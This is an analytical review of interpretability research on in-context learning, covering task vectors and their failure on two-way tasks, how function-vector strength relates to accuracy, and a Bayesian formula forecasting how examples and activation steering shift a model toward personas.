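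The slot after the query then holds what amounts to one made-up example. If the columns of $X$ and $Y$ are the $n$ inputs and answers, and $\beta$ is a list of $n$ weights, the made-up example has input $X\beta$ and answer $Y\beta$. Copy it into a prompt that contains nothing but a query, and the model's estimate of the task becomes

$$W' = (Y\beta)(X\beta)^\top$$

This has rank one no matter how many examples were combined. The linear-combination conjecture is that an injected task vector in a real language model likewise acts as a single example, formed as a weighted sum of the original examples.

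### Why one example cannot work both ways

A two-way task maps $x$ to $y$ and $y$ back to $x$. Every output of a rank-one matrix $W$ lies on one line through the origin, so if $W$ performs the task, $x$ and $y$ both lie on that line and $x = cy$ for some number $c$. Then $y = Wx = cWy = cx = c^2y$, so $c$ must be 1 or −1. A rank-one matrix can therefore do a two-way task only if $x$ and $y$ are the same vector or exact opposites.

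Here is a small case with two-dimensional vectors. Let lowercase "a" be $(1, 0)$ and uppercase "A" be $(0, 1)$. If a prompt contains the examples a → A and A → a, the sum over both examples is

$$\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

which swaps the two letters perfectly. Now blend the examples into one, with weights 0.8 and 0.2. The blended input is $(0.8, 0.2)$ and the blended answer is $(0.2, 0.8)$, so

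$$W' = \begin{pmatrix}0.2\\0.8\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.8&0.2\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.16&0.04\\0.64&0.16\end{pmatrix}$$

Given "a", this matrix returns $(0.16, 0.64)$, which correctly favors "A" over "a" by four to one. Given "A", it returns $(0.04, 0.16)$, which favors "A" by the same ratio and is wrong. With equal weights, both outputs are $(0.25, 0.25)$, so the model can only guess. Either way, it gets half the queries right.

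Opposites do not have this problem. If "happy" is $(1, 0)$ and "sad" is $(-1, 0)$, the single example happy → sad gives a matrix that multiplies the first coordinate by −1, which maps each word to the other.

### The test in Llama-7B

Dong and colleagues built "bijection tasks" by merging a task with its reverse. For example, the correct answer to the prompt "a → A, B → b, c → C, D →" is "d". They compared ordinary prompting with task vectors in Llama-7B, using ten examples for each method. They report task vector accuracy at the best-performing layer, which favors task vectors. The table gives accuracy in percent.

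| Task | One way: ordinary | One way: vector | Reverse: ordinary | Reverse: vector | Two-way: ordinary | Two-way: vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowercase, uppercase | 100 | 91 | 100 | 99 | 100 | 55 |
| English, French | 83 | 84 | 82 | 70 | 54 | 35 |
| English, Italian | 84 | 78 | 82 | 74 | 70 | 47 |
| English, Spanish | 92 | 88 | 89 | 75 | 64 | 43 |
| Present, gerund | 99 | 95 | 100 | 97 | 80 | 41 |
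| Present, past | 98 | 91 | 99 | 96 | 52 | 33 |
| Present, past perfect | 82 | 82 | 94 | 65 | 55 | 33 |
| Singular, plural | 88 | 78 | 94 | 89 | 76 | 51 |
| Copying a letter | | | | | 100 | 98 |
| Antonyms | | | | | 83 | 73 |

The first row shows the clearest result. Llama-7B swaps the case of a letter perfectly from ten examples, and a task vector for either direction alone is at least 91% accurate, but the vector for the two-way task is only 55% accurate. According to Dong and colleagues, it usually produces the right letter but does not reliably get the case right. Task vectors work well for copying and antonyms, the two tasks the researchers match to the identity and negation exceptions.

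The other rows are harder to interpret because ordinary prompting also does worse on them. It averages 69% on the eight merged tasks, down from 92% on the single-direction tasks. Llama-7B evidently has difficulty inferring from ten mixed examples that it should translate French words into English and English words into French. Some of the vectors' failure on these tasks therefore occurs because the model does not learn the task. The vectors still fall further, from about 85% to 42%.

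### A remedy with a small effect

If a single task vector has too little rank, several should help. Dong and colleagues tested this in Llama-13B and Pythia-12B on prompts that already contained one to four worked examples. They put a separately extracted task vector at every arrow instead of only the last.

The extra vectors raised accuracy on two-way tasks in all eight comparisons, but only by 0.6 to 2.1 points, often less than the spread between repeated trials. In Llama-13B with four examples, ordinary prompting scored 67.2%, one vector 70.4% and a vector at every arrow 72.5%. If rank were the only obstacle, five vectors should have done much better than one. Dong and colleagues attribute this to real models relying mostly on the last arrow, because only that position can attend to the entire prompt, whereas every position can in their linear model. This difference makes the experiment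 a weak test of the theory, and the result doesn't show what several vectors would do in a prompt with no worked examples.

### From the linear model to a real one

Several assumptions of the derivation do not hold in Llama, which has MLPs and ordinary attention. The main proof also assumes that inputs and answers are stored in separate halves of each vector, though Dong and colleagues extend part of it to the case where they overlap. In the linear model, the blended slots improve predictions only if training randomly drops tokens, because the blend then serves as a backup. Many language models are trained without such dropout, but Dong and colleagues suggest that other disturbances, such as normalization, play the same role.

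A bigger difficulty is that the rank-one formula, taken literally, rules out tasks that task vectors can perform. All its outputs lie on one line, so a model that picks the word best aligned with the output can give at most two different answers. Uppercasing the alphabet requires 26, yet task vectors uppercase letters 91% of the time in Llama-7B. Dong and colleagues also tested task vectors inside their own trained linear models, but only on rank-one tasks, where the vectors performed about as well as one ordinary example.

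So some other part of a real model must supply the letter, and the vector perhaps supplies only the kind of answer wanted. This fits the errors on uppercase and lowercase, where the model gives the right letter in the wrong case. It also fits Todd and colleagues' conclusion that function vectors trigger computation in later layers.

Todd and colleagues had made a related argument from two-way tasks in 2023. Suppose a function vector simply added a fixed offset $v$ to a word's embedding (the vector that stands for the word). For antonyms, $w + v = w'$ and $w' + v = w$ would both have to hold, which forces $v = 0$. Since their antonym vector worked, they concluded that it triggers a nonlinear function. But a model that can follow the instruction "give the opposite" could in principle also follow "swap the case", so the architecture doesn't rule out a vector for that two-way task. The limit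 may apply only to vectors extracted from prompts. *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* reports that directly trained task vectors are more accurate than extracted ones. A trained vector that swapped case reliably would count heavily against the rank-one account.

The prediction may still hold because it also follows from a weaker claim, that a task vector carries about as much information as one good example. The example a → A fits "make it uppercase" and "swap the case" equally well, so no single example can identify the two-way task. Blending it with B → b doesn't help, since the blend suggests both uppercasing and lowercasing. By contrast, happy → sad is enough to suggest antonyms. Dong and colleagues' larger runs are consistent with this claim. On two-way tasks, ordinary prompts with one example scored 45% in Llama-13B and 42% in Pythia-12B, while a task vector with no examples scored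 51% and 42%. On grammatical tasks such as forming plurals, the vector in Llama-13B scored 85%, against 56% for one ordinary example, so the blended example is better than a typical one when all the examples agree.

An earlier failure supports the same conclusion. *Distributed Rule Vectors is A Key Mechanism* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2024) gave LLaMA-7B strings of one to ten characters and asked it to answer 0 for strings shorter than six characters and 1 for the rest. One example is not enough to find that boundary. On strings made from only two letters, where guessing gives 50%, ordinary prompting reached 78% and a task vector reached 57%, or 61% when averaged over many prompts. Copying over the internal states at all the answer positions reached 66%. Dong and colleagues may well be right that nobody had previously identified the limitation on bijection tasks, but task vectors had already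 failed on tasks that need several examples.

### The five questions applied

No dated record shows that the prediction came before the experiment. Dong and colleagues say in the abstract that they predicted the failure and then confirmed it, and they repeat this in the abstract of the 2026 conference version of *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, which renames the conjecture "Task Vectors as Representative Demonstrations". That order is plausible, because it would be odd to build a prompt that mixes uppercasing with lowercasing without some reason to expect a failure. The antonym exception deserves less credit, because two papers had already reported that antonym vectors work, and Dong and colleagues give no measurement showing that a model represents "happy" and "sad" as opposites.

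The prediction was derived without fitting any number to Llama's results. But the same formula also implies failures that don't occur, so the correct prediction is stronger evidence for the idea of a single blended example than for the rank-one limit.

The theory predicts the kind of failure but not how often it occurs. Accuracy of either 55% or 20% on the case-swapping task would be compatible with it. If we also assume that the vector gives the right direction half the time, two-way accuracy should be half the average one-way accuracy. Across the eight merged tasks, this calculation gives an average of 42%, the same as the measured average. For single tasks it is off by up to 14 points, as with the past tense (47% against a measured 33%). Dong and colleagues did not make this calculation. This report makes it with the results already known, so it is not a prediction, though it could be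 tested on new tasks.

The theory comes from tiny networks doing regression, and the test used language models with billions of parameters, so both the models and the tasks were new. The test covered only short, simple tasks.

The theory predicts better than a simple behavioral baseline. Task vectors keep about 92% of ordinary accuracy on the one-way tasks, and applying that share to the two-way tasks gives a forecast of 64%, which is 21 points too high on average. For case-swapping, the same method forecasts 92%, but the measured accuracy was 55%. A stronger baseline is a forecaster who had read Zheng and colleagues and concluded that a vector fails whenever a task takes several examples to identify. Without any theory of rank, that forecaster would also have expected trouble with two-way tasks and success on copying and antonyms.

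## From the number of examples to the strength of a function vector

Dong and colleagues' theory implied which tasks a single vector would fail on, but not how often. To forecast a rate, such as 70% accuracy after five examples, a researcher has to know how strong each effect inside the model is. Several papers from 2026 measured some of these strengths. A forecast built from them would need four links:

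1. The number of examples determines the strength of the task signal, for instance the length of the function vector.
2. The signal raises the logit of the right answer relative to the others. The right answer's lead over its best rival is the margin, measured in nats.
3. The margin determines the probability of the right answer. If only two answers are plausible and the margin is $m$, that probability is $1/(1+e^{-m})$.
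4. A model that always gives its likeliest answer is right whenever the margin is positive. If margins on different prompts follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, accuracy is $\Phi(\mu/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a value.

### Errors on the steep part of the curve

As an invented example, suppose a signal of strength $s$ produces an average margin of $4s - 12$ nats, and margins vary between prompts with a standard deviation of 1 nat. The −12 reflects how strongly the model prefers other words when it has no examples.

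| Signal strength | Average margin | Probability at the average margin | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | −2.4 | 8% | 1% |
| 2.7 | −1.2 | 23% | 12% |
| 3.0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 3.3 | 1.2 | 77% | 88% |
| 3.6 | 2.4 | 92% | 99% |
| 6.0 | 12 | above 99.9% | above 99.9% |

If a researcher forecasts a strength of 3.0 and the true value is 3.3, she is off by 10% on strength but by 38 percentage points on accuracy. If she forecasts 6.0 and the true value is 6.6, the same 10% error leaves her accuracy forecast right. Accuracy is therefore easy to forecast when it is near 0% or 100% and hard to forecast in between, where forecasts would be most useful.

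Gemma 2-2B has a similarly steep curve. In *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, Melissa Wessel added a function vector for the ABA pattern at layer 12, with no examples in the prompt, and tested it at six scales.

| Scale | 1 | 5 | 10 | 25 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 2% | 22% | 55% | 86% | 84.5% | 21.5% |

Doubling the scale from 5 to 10 raised accuracy by 33 points, but doubling it from 25 to 50 made almost no difference. The collapse in accuracy at a scale of 100 doesn't follow from the four links. Presumably a vector that large overwhelms everything else in the residual stream.

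Some theory covers the middle links. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) derives how the probability of a next token changes with the strength of an added vector, under the simplifying assumption that the trained model exactly reproduces the next-token probabilities of its training data.

### Whether the contributions of examples add up

The first link has two parts, because a vector has a direction and a length. The direction seems to settle after a few examples. *Quantifying Aleatoric Uncertainty of In-Context Learning* (2026) extracted function vectors from Llama 2 7B using prompts with 4 to 10 examples, and found that each additional example changed the direction less. *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations* found that, in a 4-billion-parameter vision-language model, an injected vector worked about equally well whether it was extracted from prompts with two, four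 or eight examples. But those vectors were averaged over many prompts, so even the two-example version drew on many examples. Neither result shows how a function vector's strength grows with the number of examples in a single prompt.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, studied single prompts. They used six open models of 1 to 27 billion parameters and ten simple tasks, such as naming capitals. For each prompt, they summed the outputs of the function-vector heads at the last token to get that prompt's own vector $v$. Then they blocked attention so that the last token could see only the query and one example, and extracted a vector $v_i$ for each example $i$ in this way. If the examples' contributions add up, then

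$$v \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i v_i$$

where the weight $w_i$ depends on an example's position in the prompt but is the same for every prompt in a batch. For capitals with five examples in Gemma 2-2B, the weights were 0.17, 0.36, 0.23, 0.19 and 0.18.

The sum matched the real vector closely. In Gemma 2-2B, the average cosine similarity was at least 0.925, and the sum explained at least 87.5% of the variation. A close match was not guaranteed, because each head's attention weights depend on the whole prompt. However, when Wang and colleagues used example vectors from the wrong prompts, the cosine similarity was still often 0.80 to 0.85. Most of the match therefore comes from what all prompts for a task have in common, and a smaller part from the particular examples.

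Additivity alone is not enough for a forecast, because doubling the number of examples need not double the vector's length. A head's attention weights sum to 1, so extra examples take some attention away from the earlier ones. Wang and colleagues fitted separate weights for each number of examples and gave no rule for predicting the weights at ten examples from those at three. The fit was somewhat looser in a small check with 20 examples on two tasks and two models, with cosine similarities from 0.85 to 0.97.

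The weights also depend on how clearly each example identifies the rule. In a past-tense task, "make → made" identifies the rule, but "let → let" fits plain copying equally well. Wang and colleagues built prompts with two ambiguous examples for every clear one. With ten examples, the three clear ones received 32% of the attention on examples when the model processed each example in isolation, and 61% when later examples could draw on earlier ones. In a capitalization task with five examples, the two clear ones had weights of 0.51 and 0.48, and the other three had weights between −0.09 and 0.18. Two examples therefore supplied nearly the whole vector, which a forecast based only on the number of examples would not capture.

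The published weights include the same five numbers for two different tasks, so at least one entry is probably a mistake. Wang and colleagues also prove, for a simplified one-layer model, that the best solution puts more attention on clear examples than on ambiguous ones. They built that model to explain what they had already found, and it gives the direction of the difference but not its size.

### Choosing the scale by the result

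Wang and colleagues test a vector by adding it to prompts without examples at many layers and scales, and report the highest accuracy. In Gemma 2-2B, they search the first ten layers and scales from 1 to 25. By this measure, the vector rebuilt from the individual examples recovers most of the real vector's effect.

A high maximum accuracy shows that some amount of this vector at some layer is sufficient to make the model perform the task. It isn't a forecast, because the experimenter needs the accuracy to choose the layer and scale. To forecast, she would have to fix both before seeing any accuracy on the new task.

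The search also hides differences in vector strength, which the first link is about. Suppose that the vector from three examples has length 1, the vector from ten examples has length 2, and both point in the same direction. If the model responds best to a total length of 24, the search will choose a scale of 24 for the first vector and 12 for the second. Both vectors will then give the same accuracy, say 85%, even if the model gets 40% right with three examples in the prompt and 90% right with ten. The best-case score shows only that the two directions are equally good.

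Taking the maximum also inflates the result. If 50 settings all had a true accuracy of 50%, and the experimenter tested each on a separate set of 100 prompts, the best would score about 61% by luck. In practice the settings are related and usually share prompts, so the inflation is smaller.

Scales do not carry over from one model to another. Wang and colleagues searched scales up to 25 or 30 in the Gemma models but only up to 4 in two of the three Llama models.

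### Reading heads and untuned patching

Wessel chose one setting, layer 12 and scale 25, because it was near the peak for both rules. The earlier accuracies of 86% on ABA and 89% on ABB come from that setting and also show sufficiency. At a scale of 1, the same vector gave 2% accuracy on ABA, compared with 99% from ten real examples. Gemma 2 rescales the output of each attention block before adding it to the residual stream, so a scale of 1 may understate the strength of the signal in an ordinary run.

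In another experiment in the paper, Wessel copied the outputs of 16 heads from a run with ten examples into a run with none, without scaling them. Seven were symbolic induction heads, and the other nine were retrieval heads, which come later and fetch the token that the rule requires. Accuracy rose from 1% to 56% on ABA and from 8% to 73% on ABB. Copying randomly chosen heads did nothing. The 56% is a better estimate than the 86% of how much these heads contribute at their normal strength, and it leaves a large part of the 99% unexplained.

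The retrieval heads also matter for the second link. When Wessel injected the vector and disabled the nine retrieval heads, accuracy fell from 86% to 13% on ABA and from 89% to 29% on ABB. The injected vector therefore specifies the rule but can't produce the answer without those heads. A forecast would need to account for how strongly they respond to the vector, as well as how strong the vector is.

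The paper comes closest to the first link in a series of patching measurements. Wessel took pairs of prompts that followed different rules, copied one head's output from one prompt to the other, and recorded how far the difference between the two answers' logits moved. These are the results for the leading symbolic induction head in each model:

| Model | 1 example | 2 examples | 4 examples | 10 examples |
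|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2-2B | 1.40 | 2.73 | 5.78 | 9.02 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 1.47 | 2.55 | 4.60 | 6.39 |
| Qwen 3-4B | 2.20 | 3.51 | 2.59 | 1.67 |

In Gemma 2-2B, the head's effect quadrupled between one and four examples while ABA accuracy rose from 17% to 93%. From four to ten examples the effect grew by another 56%, but accuracy had only 6 points left to gain, as expected from the steep curve. In Qwen 3-4B, however, the leading head's effect was smaller at ten examples than at one. Wessel notes that the effect seems to spread across more heads in this model as examples are added. Someone who tracked only the leading head would have forecast that Qwen gets worse with more examples.

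The measurements also come only from pairs of prompts that the model answered correctly. Gemma 2-2B gets few ABA prompts right with one example, so the value of 1.40 probably comes from prompts where the signal was stronger than usual.

### Readers, brakes and a formula for attention

Gao and Gao (*A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, 2026) measured effects directly as changes in the margin. They studied three base models of 3 to 4 billion parameters on prompts that label short sentences with arbitrary words, such as "foo" for pleasant experiences and "bar" for unpleasant ones. In their account, middle-layer heads write the class of each sentence into the position of its label. At the end of the prompt, about 90 later heads, called readers, attend to labels whose class matches the new sentence and copy them. About two dozen other heads, called brakes, make the most recent label less likely.

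They chose each set of heads on one set of prompts, then tested it on fresh prompts and compared it with random heads from the same layers. In Qwen3-4B, disabling 20 readers lowered the margin by 0.74 nats, while disabling 20 random heads raised it by 0.02. Disabling 24 brakes raised the margin by 1.39 nats, while disabling random heads raised it by 0.22. The average margin with all heads working was 0.68, which means the probability of the right label on a typical prompt was roughly 66%. It would be about 49% without the readers and 89% without the brakes. The fresh prompts came from the same pools of sentences, so the test rules out that the heads only mattered on the prompts used to choose them, but it doesn't cover a new kind of task.

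The paper also has a formula for part of the first link. Suppose that $n_m$ of the $N$ labels in a prompt match the new sentence. A reader's total attention to the matching labels should then be

$$m = \frac{n_m e^{L}}{n_m e^{L} + (N - n_m) + c}$$

Here $m$ is attention rather than margin, and $L$ is how strongly the head favors a matching label over a non-matching one. The constant $c$ stands for everything else in the prompt, including the first position, which receives attention that these heads don't use. Gao and Gao fitted the constants for each head on prompts with twelve examples. With the same constants, the formula predicted attention on prompts with one example per label, with a median error of 0.07 in Qwen and 0.04 in Llama.

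For prompts with 18 examples, Gao and Gao decided in advance that a median error below 0.07 would count as success. The errors were 0.15 and 0.13, nearly always because the formula predicted too much attention. The formula predicts that a head that puts 0.18 of its attention on six matching labels will put about 0.25 on nine. One Qwen reader put 0.18 on six and 0.19 on nine. Each head seems to have a roughly fixed amount of attention for matching labels, which extra examples divide further. Gao and Gao say they can describe this but not yet explain it.

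They also predicted the size of an effect for the second link. They first measured how much each head writes directly to the margin. The contributions of all components add up to the model's actual margin with an average error below 0.05 nats. From these measurements, they predicted that disabling the seven heads with the largest direct effects would lower the margin by 0.3 to 0.5 nats. It fell by 0.16 nats, with a 95% interval from a fall of 0.56 to a rise of 0.24. The sum holds for an intact model, but other components can respond differently once heads are disabled.

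Gao and Gao say they wrote down their predictions for some later experiments before collecting the data. For example, they expected the total effect of the brakes to grow with model size, but it rose to 3.8 nats at 4 billion parameters and then fell to 3.3 at 8 billion. The paper doesn't include a dated list of the predictions, but it reports enough wrong ones to make the claim believable.

### What a forecast would look like

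None of the three studies measures every link.

| Study | Examples to signal | Signal to margin | Margin to accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Measured; weights refitted for each number of examples | Missing | Missing; accuracy comes from the best layer and scale |
| Wessel | Measured for single heads | Measured for single heads, missing for the injected vector | Missing; the injected vector's scale is tuned on accuracy |
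| Gao and Gao | Attention formula, which fails on longer prompts | Measured for heads and sets of heads | Missing; most results stop at the margin |

To connect them, a researcher could take several tasks that one vector can express, measure how the margin depends on signal strength, and fix all the constants. She would then measure the signal on a new task with a few examples in the prompt and record the accuracy she expects with more examples.

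Suppose she finds the relation from the invented table, $4s - 12$ with a standard deviation of 1. On the new task, the signal strength is 1.5 with one example, 2.1 with two and 2.7 with four. Each doubling adds 0.6, so she expects a strength of 3.3 with eight examples, which gives 88% accuracy. If her estimate of the strength could be off by 10% either way, the accuracy could be anywhere from 45% to 99%. To predict accuracy to within 10 points, she would need to know the strength to within about 3%. The attention formula overshot by about 30% when one Qwen reader went from six matching labels to nine.

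Her forecast of 88% would still look impressive, because the accuracies measured so far, close to 0% with one or two examples and 12% with four, give little reason to expect it. But a colleague could make the same forecast without knowing about function vectors. If he also recorded the model's output probabilities, he would see the average margin rise from −6 to −3.6 to −1.2, and extending the trend to 1.2 would give him 88%. He would be fitting a curve to behavior, as other researchers have done for personas.

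The mechanism is more useful when the prompt changes in a way that the trend doesn't cover. Gao and Gao found that these models have trouble using a label that appears only once, unless other labels in the prompt repeat. They trace this to an internal signal that registers repeated labels and moves the readers' attention toward the examples. A researcher could therefore predict that, in an untested model, giving two unrelated examples the same label will raise accuracy on a third label that appears once. Extending a trend in margins would give no reason to expect this.

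The size of the effect would be harder to predict. When no label repeats, Qwen3-4B answers with one of the labels on 10% of prompts, whereas Llama-3.2-3B does so on 67%. The same mechanism can therefore improve Llama much less, and the researcher would have to measure this baseline in each new model before she could predict the size of the improvement.

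## Forecasting how many examples change a model's persona

In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) fitted a formula with four constants directly to a language model's behavior, rather than measuring each link between the examples in a prompt and the model's accuracy. The formula forecasts how many examples it takes before the model answers questions the way a particular persona would, such as a narcissist. It also covers activation steering.

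Each example in the prompt is a yes-or-no question followed by the answer the persona would give. If $p$ is the probability that the model gives the persona's answer to the next question, the formula is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a\,m + b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

where $N$ is the number of examples, $m$ is the strength of the steering (0 for none), and $a$, $b$, $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ are constants. The left side is called the log odds. With two possible answers it is the same quantity as the margin, so 0 means a probability of 50% and −4 means about 2%.

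### Examples as evidence

The formula comes from Bayes' rule, which describes how a rational learner should revise a belief. Let $c$ be the hypothesis that the persona is the right one to adopt, $c'$ the hypothesis that it is not, and $x$ the examples in the prompt. Then

$$\frac{p(c \mid x)}{p(c' \mid x)} = \frac{p(c)}{p(c')} \times \frac{p(x \mid c)}{p(x \mid c')}$$

The first factor on the right is the prior odds, or how plausible the persona was before any examples. The second is how much better the persona explains the examples than its alternative. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. The constant $b$ is the log of the prior odds, which is well below zero for a persona that the model rarely adopts by default.

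For the second factor, Bigelow and colleagues assume that each answer that conflicts with a hypothesis lowers that hypothesis's log-likelihood by a fixed amount. Every example in the prompt matches the persona, so only $c'$ loses log-likelihood, by the same amount each time. The evidence for the persona should then grow in proportion to $N$.

Real models learn more slowly than that. Earlier studies of long prompts had found that a model's loss on the $n$-th example falls toward a floor as a power law, so that the part above the floor is $A/n^{\alpha}$. Adding this up over $N$ examples gives approximately

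$$\sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{A}{n^{\alpha}} \approx \frac{A}{1-\alpha}\,N^{1-\alpha}$$

Bigelow and colleagues use this total as the evidence and write $\gamma$ for $A/(1-\alpha)$. With $\alpha = 0.3$, doubling the number of examples multiplies the evidence by 1.62 instead of 2.

The exponent is therefore an accommodation. It brings the formula into line with a pattern that was already known, and it measures how far the model falls short of the Bayesian learner that the derivation started from. (An intermediate equation in the paper has its signs reversed, which would make the persona less likely as examples accumulate. The final formula has them the right way round.)

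### Steering as a change to the prior

Bigelow and colleagues compute a steering vector $d$ by averaging the model's internal state at the last token over questions that end with the persona's answer, then subtracting the average over questions that end with the opposite answer. They multiply $d$ by $m$ and add it to the model's state at one layer.

They expect this to add a constant to the log odds because they assume the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a model stores each concept as a direction in its internal state, nearly perpendicular to the directions of other concepts. If so, the log odds of the persona are a weighted sum $w \cdot v$ of the numbers in the state $v$, plus a constant. Steering changes this sum to

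$$w \cdot (v + m\,d) = w \cdot v + m\,(w \cdot d)$$

The added term does not contain $v$, so it shifts the log odds by the same amount for every prompt. In Bayesian terms, a shift that does not depend on the evidence is a change to the prior. If the hypothesis held exactly, the constant $a$ would equal the squared length of $d$. Bigelow and colleagues fit $a$ to behavior instead, because the vectors they extract are not exactly the concept directions.

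The formula therefore implies that the effects of examples and steering add in log odds, so a given amount of steering shifts the log odds equally whether the prompt contains two examples or 60. This could easily have been wrong, for instance if steering had a much weaker effect once the prompt already contained a lot of evidence.

### The crossover point

The model becomes more likely than not to answer as the persona when the log odds reach 0. Solving for $N$ gives the crossover point:

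$$N^*(m) = \left[-\frac{a\,m + b}{\gamma}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

Suppose, with invented constants, that $b = -4$, $\gamma = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.3$. Without steering, $N^*$ is $8^{1/0.7}$, or about 20 examples. If steering adds 1 to the log odds, $N^*$ falls to $6^{1/0.7}$, or about 13. Without steering, a learner with no discount ($\alpha = 0$) would need 8 examples. The forecast is also sensitive to $\alpha$, since raising it from 0.3 to 0.4 without steering increases $N^*$ from about 20 to 32.

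| Examples | 0 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering, $\alpha = 0.3$ | 2% | 6% | 14% | 37% | 84% | 99% |
| Steering adds 1, $\alpha = 0.3$ | 5% | 16% | 30% | 62% | 93% | above 99% |
| No steering, $\alpha = 0.4$ | 2% | 5% | 9% | 20% | 50% | 89% |

The same steering raises the probability by 3 points with no examples, about 25 points at 16 examples, and less than one point at 64, so effects that are additive in log odds are far from additive in behavior. The effect on the number of examples also varies. Successive units of steering lower $N^*$ from 20 to 13, then to 7, then to 3.

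Bigelow and colleagues think the steep part of the curve near the crossover matters for AI safety because a model's behavior could shift suddenly once a conversation passes some length.

### The five personas

The main experiments used the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. The five personas were psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. Each had 1,000 questions, half with "yes" as the persona's answer and half with "no", so a model could not succeed by always giving the same answer.

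Bigelow and colleagues chose personas that they expected the model to adopt rarely by default but almost completely within 128 examples. This let them see the whole curve, but it also means they tested the formula on personas that were likely to produce one.

The experiment used 25 example counts from 0 to 128 and 29 steering strengths. For each of the 725 combinations, the probability of the persona's answer was averaged over 100 randomly drawn prompts. The four constants were then fitted separately for every persona and model.

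To test the fit, they left out three neighboring steering strengths at a time (two in the last round), fitted the constants to the rest, and forecast the behavior at the missing strengths. After ten rounds, they had a forecast for every combination. These are the correlations between forecast and measured values:

| Model | Probability of the persona's answer | Crossover point |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.98 | 0.97 |
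| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.98 | not reported |

The formula also did well on a task without personas, in which the examples gave financial sentences systematically wrong sentiment labels. The correlation was 0.96, even though that task has three possible labels instead of two. The correlation was lower (0.87) for openness, a trait that models already tend to display.

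Overfitting is not a serious worry because the formula has only four constants and fits 725 averages. The close match is therefore good evidence that the curves have roughly this shape and that the effects of examples and steering add in log odds.

### What the held-out test covers

As with Aoyama and colleagues' law, the high correlation is weak evidence of precision, here because most of the 725 values lie near 0% or 100%. For example, if the first row of the table of invented probabilities were the truth and the last row were the forecast, the forecast would put the crossover at 32 examples instead of 20, and at 24 examples it would give 35% instead of 65%. Yet the two rows, extended to all 25 example counts, would still have a correlation of 0.96. The average error near the crossover would be a more useful measure.

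The held-out points were also easy to forecast. Between −1 and 1, the steering strengths were only 0.1 apart, so when the formula forecast results at strengths of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, it had already been fitted to results at 0.3 and 0.7 for every example count. Someone with no theory could have estimated the missing results by interpolating between those neighbors. Bigelow and colleagues report no comparison with such a baseline.

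More importantly, they never held out example counts. The practical question is usually whether results from a few examples can forecast what happens after many, and that is much harder. Suppose the unsteered model in the first row of the table has been tested with up to eight examples. Three curves that all start at 2% and reach 14% at eight examples are:

| Curve | Probability at 4 examples | Forecast crossover |
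|---|---|---|
| $\alpha = 0$ | 5.1% | 15 examples |
| $\alpha = 0.3$ | 6.4% | 20 examples |
| $\alpha = 0.4$ | 7.0% | 23 examples |

The curves differ by less than 2 percentage points at four examples, but their forecasts range from 15 to 23. A researcher would need precise measurements at four examples to choose between them.

*Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) tested this kind of extrapolation using only model behavior. They derived a formula from Bayes' rule in which log odds grow in proportion to the number of examples, as they would with $\alpha = 0$, and the growth rate includes a fitted constant for how efficiently the model learns from each example. They trained small GPT-2-style models on artificial text from five random generators, fitted the formula to the first 5% of each learning curve, and forecast the rest. The typical error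 was 4.9% of the average probability, compared with 6.2% for a plain power law and 8.1% and 11.4% for two other curves.

For real models, the evidence is weaker. Arora and colleagues fitted four formulas to data from seven models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, but did not forecast unseen parts of the data. Each formula had an average error of 16% or 17%, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. The researchers concluded that their results were compatible with Bayesian learning but did not establish it, because other formulas fitted equally well.

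Bigelow and colleagues did not test whether constants fitted to one persona or model work for another, and their results suggest that this would fail. Llama-3.1-70B began to match the personas after only a few examples, in many cases much sooner than the 8-billion-parameter model, so constants from the smaller model would have predicted too late a crossover. Forecasting for a new persona or model requires measuring its curve first.

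### How much comes from the model's internals

None of the four constants comes from a measurement of the model's components. Without the Bayesian vocabulary, the formula is an ordinary logistic regression on $m$ and $N^{1-\alpha}$, and a statistician might well have tried it first without knowing anything about the model's internal representations.

Steering depends on the model's internals, since the vector comes from its own activations. But Bigelow and colleagues found the best layer for steering by testing every second layer to see where behavior changed most. This was layer 12 for Llama-3.1-8B, 14 for Qwen and 20 for Gemma. Steering at other layers usually had no clear effect. The linear representation hypothesis gives a reason to expect the effects of steering and examples to add up, but it did not predict which layer to steer or how strong the effect would be.

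The formula also doesn't account for the limits of additivity. With strong steering, the probability of the persona's answer drifted toward 50%, even in prompts with many examples. For Llama-3.1-8B, the expected curve appeared at steering strengths between −3 and 3 for the first three personas, but only between −1.5 and 1.5 for the two nihilistic ones. Bigelow and colleagues say that very strong steering pushes the model's state outside the region where the linear assumption holds. This is plausible, but they located the edge of that region by observing where behavior broke down.

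In some models, including phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect. The paper suggests that such a model may represent the persona nonlinearly, that the method of extracting vectors may be inadequate, or that the model may not represent the persona as a distinct concept. In any of these cases, the theory applies only to models in which steering has already been seen to work, and nobody can tell in advance which models those will be.

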